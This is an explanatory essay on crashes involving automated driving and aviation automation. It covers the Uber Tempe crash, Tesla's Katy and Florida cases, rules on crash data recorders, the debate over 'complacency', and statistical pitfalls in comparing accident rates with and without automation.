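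Uber's managers had chosen much of this arrangement. Less than five months earlier, they had cut the crew from two people to one, while Cruise kept two in its test cars, as Fortune (2019) reports. The remaining operator had more to do, and nobody sat beside her to object if she used a phone. A camera filmed the operators, but Uber rarely checked the footage. Its self-driving division had no formal safety plan. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators said they sometimes met people crossing mid-block. Uber trained its operators for such pedestrians but had not designed the software to account for them.

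Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish between work as managers imagine it and work as people do it. Uber imagined that an operator would stay ready to take the controls for a whole shift. It could have learned from its own recordings how much the real job differed.

### An investigation and a conviction

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross the road there, which methamphetamine may have affected.

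Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They later charged the operator with negligent homicide, which carried a prison sentence of at least a year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). The offence would become a misdemeanour if she met the terms of her probation, according to ABC15.

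These outcomes are consistent, because both give the most weight to the operator's distraction. A criminal court decides whether the defendant broke the law. The NTSB looks for things that someone could change, and it sent its recommendations to Uber, Arizona, federal regulators and an association of state motor vehicle agencies. It does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of evidence in lawsuits for damages.

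The conviction is misleading only if people treat it as a full explanation. A different operator would still have worked alone, with the same software and with automatic braking disabled. When Uber resumed testing, it put a second operator in each car and monitored the operators' attention in real time.

### Katy, June 2026

A record like Tempe's may incline people to blame the machine, or its maker, for the next crash. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman who lived there. Her family said the driver had told police that he had engaged Autopilot.

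According to Shepardson (2026), in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, the car's data instead indicate that the driver engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Tesla system that can also obey traffic signals. The car was doing more than 70 mph on a residential road with a 30 mph limit. A Tesla vice president had already said publicly that the driver pressed the pedal to 100%, and the NTSB's preliminary findings confirmed it.

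The driver's reported statement may have been honest, since he had engaged an automated system on that trip. But it was a poor guide to the cause, which depended on whether the driver or the system was controlling the speed at the end. Anyone who had counted the crash as a failure of automated driving would have had to correct the record within weeks.

A pedal sensor records how far the driver pressed, but not whether he meant to, mistook the accelerator for the brake or was confused about what the car was doing. The findings also leave open whether a car should respond to a full press of the accelerator on such a road. But drivers sometimes need to override the automation quickly, and the BMW tested around Düsseldorf had the opposite fault of not responding to the accelerator when its driver needed it.

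### What cars record and what US rules leave out

Investigators could settle the main question about Katy because the car had recorded its driver's inputs and the state of its automation. To answer the first four of the five questions, investigators need to know which mode was on and when it changed, what the sensors detected, which alerts the car gave, where the driver was looking, and what both the driver and the system did with the steering, brakes and accelerator. They also need a record of any faults and of any attempt to switch on a function that the car refused. All of these records need to be timed by the same clock.

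Nearly all new cars in the US have an event data recorder, which stores figures such as speed around the time of a crash. A federal regulation sets out what it must store. In 2024 NHTSA extended the required recording period from 5 to 20 seconds and raised the rate from two readings a second to ten. The regulation still requires no data about driver assistance or automation, which the NTSB had asked for in 2017, after the Williston crash. NHTSA planned to consider new requirements but dropped the plan in 2025.

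The European Union has gone further by requiring recorders to show the state of every safety and accident-avoidance system for the 30 seconds before a crash. The rules have applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new passenger cars since July 2024. They cover the parts of partial automation, including cruise control and automatic steering, though they do not mention partial automation by name.

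Without a recording requirement, the data that survives a crash depends on the manufacturer. In the two BlueCruise crashes of 2024, the module that records the system's operation saved no data from one crash and only two seconds of data from before the other. No recorder on either car stored whether the function that adjusts cruise speed to the speed limit was on. Investigators also needed Ford's help to read the data, and the local police could not have found out on their own that the drivers were using the hands-free system.

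A manufacturer also has to learn that a crash has happened. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, including any that kill someone, set off an airbag or send someone to hospital. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later from the NTSB. Ford's cars send data to the company, but the data don't include whether an airbag has deployed.

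By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, and no other carmaker had reported more than 99. Tesla learned of most of its incidents from data its cars sent automatically, so the gap partly reflects how well companies detect crashes. A company that knew less about its cars would look safer in the database. The NTSB concluded that crashes of Level 2 cars are probably underreported. In 2026 it asked NHTSA to require that these cars notify their makers of reportable crashes and record alerts, faults, and when each system was available, in use or refused.

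### Does "complacency" explain anything?

An investigator has to interpret even perfect records. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel objected to one common interpretation, that an operator who missed a failure was complacent. If the only evidence of complacency is that the operator missed the failure, the investigator has relabelled the outcome without explaining it.

Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that a claim of this kind is hard to refute, because any missed signal confirms it, and that people easily apply it to situations unlike those in which researchers developed it. They wanted investigators to replace these broad labels with specific, observable things, such as which instrument the person looked at, how often, and what else the person had to do at the time.

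Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as scientific concepts. They argued that researchers can measure these separately from performance, that many experiments support them, and that they help to predict problems and choose remedies. The concept of complacency can be defended in a similar way. Parasuraman's 1993 experiment could have found no difference between people using automation of constant reliability and people using automation whose reliability varied. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey went further in 2008 by comparing the readings that trainees checked with the readings they needed to verify an aid's advice. This comparison measures insufficient checking even when the advice is right and nothing goes wrong.

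Both sides have a good point about different uses of the word "complacency". An experimenter can avoid circular reasoning by measuring directly how often people check the automation. An investigator who infers complacency from the crash alone is arguing in a circle, and also needs some standard of how often the person should have checked, as Moray and Inagaki argued.

At Tempe the NTSB had independent evidence, because video showed how the operator had watched the road for the whole trip. By any standard she looked away too much. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", but the video can't show why she looked away. She may have trusted the car after 73 uneventful loops, which would fit the NTSB's label better, or she may have been bored and willing to break a rule whatever she thought of the car.

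The NTSB faulted Uber as well as the operator, because complacency is a predictable effect of monitoring a reliable machine and the company had failed to guard against it. Investigators who treat complacency as a personal weakness will recommend more discipline, while those who treat it as a known hazard of the job will also look at how shifts, crews and alerts are set up.

### The moral crumple zone

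In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares an operator who is blamed for a failure of the whole system to a car's crumple zone, the part that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator may have had only limited control over what the machine did. Elish's main cases are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France 447.

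The idea describes some accidents better than others. The Lion Air pilots had never heard of the function they were fighting, so blaming them would have shielded its designers. The Tempe operator's case is less clear. Uber had made her likely to fail by giving her a tedious job and no useful alert, and she alone faced criminal charges. But she had real control over the car. She could have stopped it by braking, and an attentive person would probably have had time to do so.

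The idea could excuse any operator who worked with a badly designed machine. To help prevent this, an investigator can ask whether the operator could have known what was wrong and whether there was time to act. If both are true, the operator shares responsibility with whoever set up the job, who otherwise bears most of it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Civil courts can assign each party a numerical share of responsibility. On 25 April 2019, a man driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in the Florida Keys dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

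In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver responsible for the rest. It valued the losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report.

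The driver in the Miami case had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and Tesla argued that he was therefore the sole cause. The same kind of input was decisive in the early findings on Katy. But the Miami jury also heard about how Tesla had promoted Autopilot and where it allowed drivers to use it. A driver's override shows who controlled the speed, but not whether the driver had reason to think the car would stop for him or whether the feature should have been available on that road.

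Data from this crash were also in dispute. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find key data, and that an expert for the plaintiffs then recovered them from the car's computer.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the award, or at least to limit the punitive part to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million. They argued that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation. In September the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that the driver was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still urging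 the court to throw out the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

If the verdict stands, carmakers will find it harder to rely on a warning in the manual as a complete defence. But the 33% is one jury's judgement of one crash, and another jury could divide the fault differently on the same facts, so the figure does not measure how much Autopilot's design contributed.

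### Accident rates across airliner generations

Investigations also can't show whether automation makes travel safer overall, because nobody investigates the accidents that it prevents. For that, researchers compare accident rates.

Aviation has the longest record. In its regular accident statistics, Airbus sorts jets into four generations. The first had basic autopilots, the second had more integrated automatic flight systems, and the third introduced electronic displays and flight management computers. The fourth added computer-controlled flight with limits that stop pilots from exceeding safe angles and speeds. Each generation has had fewer fatal accidents per flight than the one before. The fourth brought a particularly large fall in accidents where crews lost control in flight, which those limits are meant to prevent.

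The Airbus A330 of Air France 447 and the Boeing 777 of Asiana 214 are both fourth-generation airliners. Automation can therefore contribute to new kinds of accident in a generation of aircraft that crashes less often than earlier ones.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from automation. Engines, weather radar, ground-proximity warnings, air traffic control and crew training improved over the same decades. Comparing aircraft generations in the same years partly solves this problem, but older jets are more likely to fly for airlines with less money and to use poorly equipped airports. Airbus also has an interest in the result because it sells fourth-generation aircraft. The decline in loss-of-control accidents is the best evidence for a specific benefit, because it matches what the new function does.

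### Partial automation in cars

Level 2 driving systems have had no comparable success. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said at a hearing in March 2026 that "these systems function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements," according to the radio station WDBO. She contrasted them with automatic emergency braking, which has proved effective.

Her statement rests partly on the insurers' study that found no fewer crashes among Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 systems. The NTSB notes that the study accounted for differences in headlights and visibility. A car with an expensive assistance package may also have better headlights, which could prevent crashes at night and make the package look effective.

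A study that finds no difference may have missed one, because it counts all of a car's crashes, including those with the system off. Suppose that 10% of a car's crashes happen on the roads and at the times when its owner uses automated steering. If the system halved those crashes, the car's overall rate would fall by only 5%, which is easy to miss. If it increased them by half, the 5% rise would be equally hard to detect. To measure the system's effect, researchers need to know how many miles each car drove with it on and on what roads. The NTSB has been asking for manufacturers to report such mileage since 2017.

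### How road type can reverse a comparison

Mileage alone isn't enough, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile than streets with junctions and pedestrians. In an invented example, people drive 100 million miles with an assistance system on and 100 million with it off.

| | Motorway | Streets | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| System on: miles | 90 million | 10 million | 100 million |
| System on: crashes | 108 | 48 | 156 |
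| System on: crashes per million miles | 1.2 | 4.8 | 1.56 |
| System off: miles | 30 million | 70 million | 100 million |
| System off: crashes | 30 | 280 | 310 |
| System off: crashes per million miles | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

A company could truthfully advertise that its drivers crash half as often with the system on, even if they crash 20% more often with it on each type of road. The overall figure would look good only because drivers use the system mostly on motorways, where crashes are rare anyway.

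To correct for this, an analyst applies the crash rates for driving without the system to the mix of roads on which people used it. That gives 90 expected crashes on motorways and 40 on streets, or 130 in total. The actual total with the system on was 156, or 20% more. The analyst must also correct for darkness, weather, the age of the car and the age of the driver in the same way.

Analysts also have to count crashes the same way for both figures in a comparison. A figure that includes only crashes that set off an airbag can't be meaningfully compared with one that includes every crash in police records. Counting only crashes with the system still on would leave out those in which it switched itself off a second before impact, which is one reason for NHTSA's 30-second window.

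### Driverless cars and their comparison groups

Driverless taxis have better evidence in their favour. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work at Waymo, published a study of 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel up to January of that year. They compared these miles with human driving on the same kinds of road in the same cities, excluding motorways, and adjusted for where in each city the cars had driven. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

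An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims, which depend less on whether anyone called the police. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers did. Because Waymo's cars are fairly new, the study also compared them with people driving recent models, many of which have emergency braking. Compared with those drivers, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

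Both studies had authors from the company that benefits from the result, but their methods avoid the worst mistakes in the invented example. The differences are also large enough to remain even if the human figures contain modest errors. Because the human groups include drunk, tired and reckless drivers, the comparison is suitable for judging what happens if robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but not whether a robotaxi drives better than a sober, attentive person. The results come from city streets, so they can't establish how safe the cars are on motorways.

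Deaths are too rare for researchers to learn much about them from these studies. In the United States, about 1.2 people die in crashes per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. The national rate covers all kinds of road, so a fair comparison for city taxis might require even more miles.

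Crash rates also leave out some kinds of harm. The Waymo car that delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout put a patient at risk without hitting anything, and a car that passes a stopped school bus endangers children but is counted only if it hits one.
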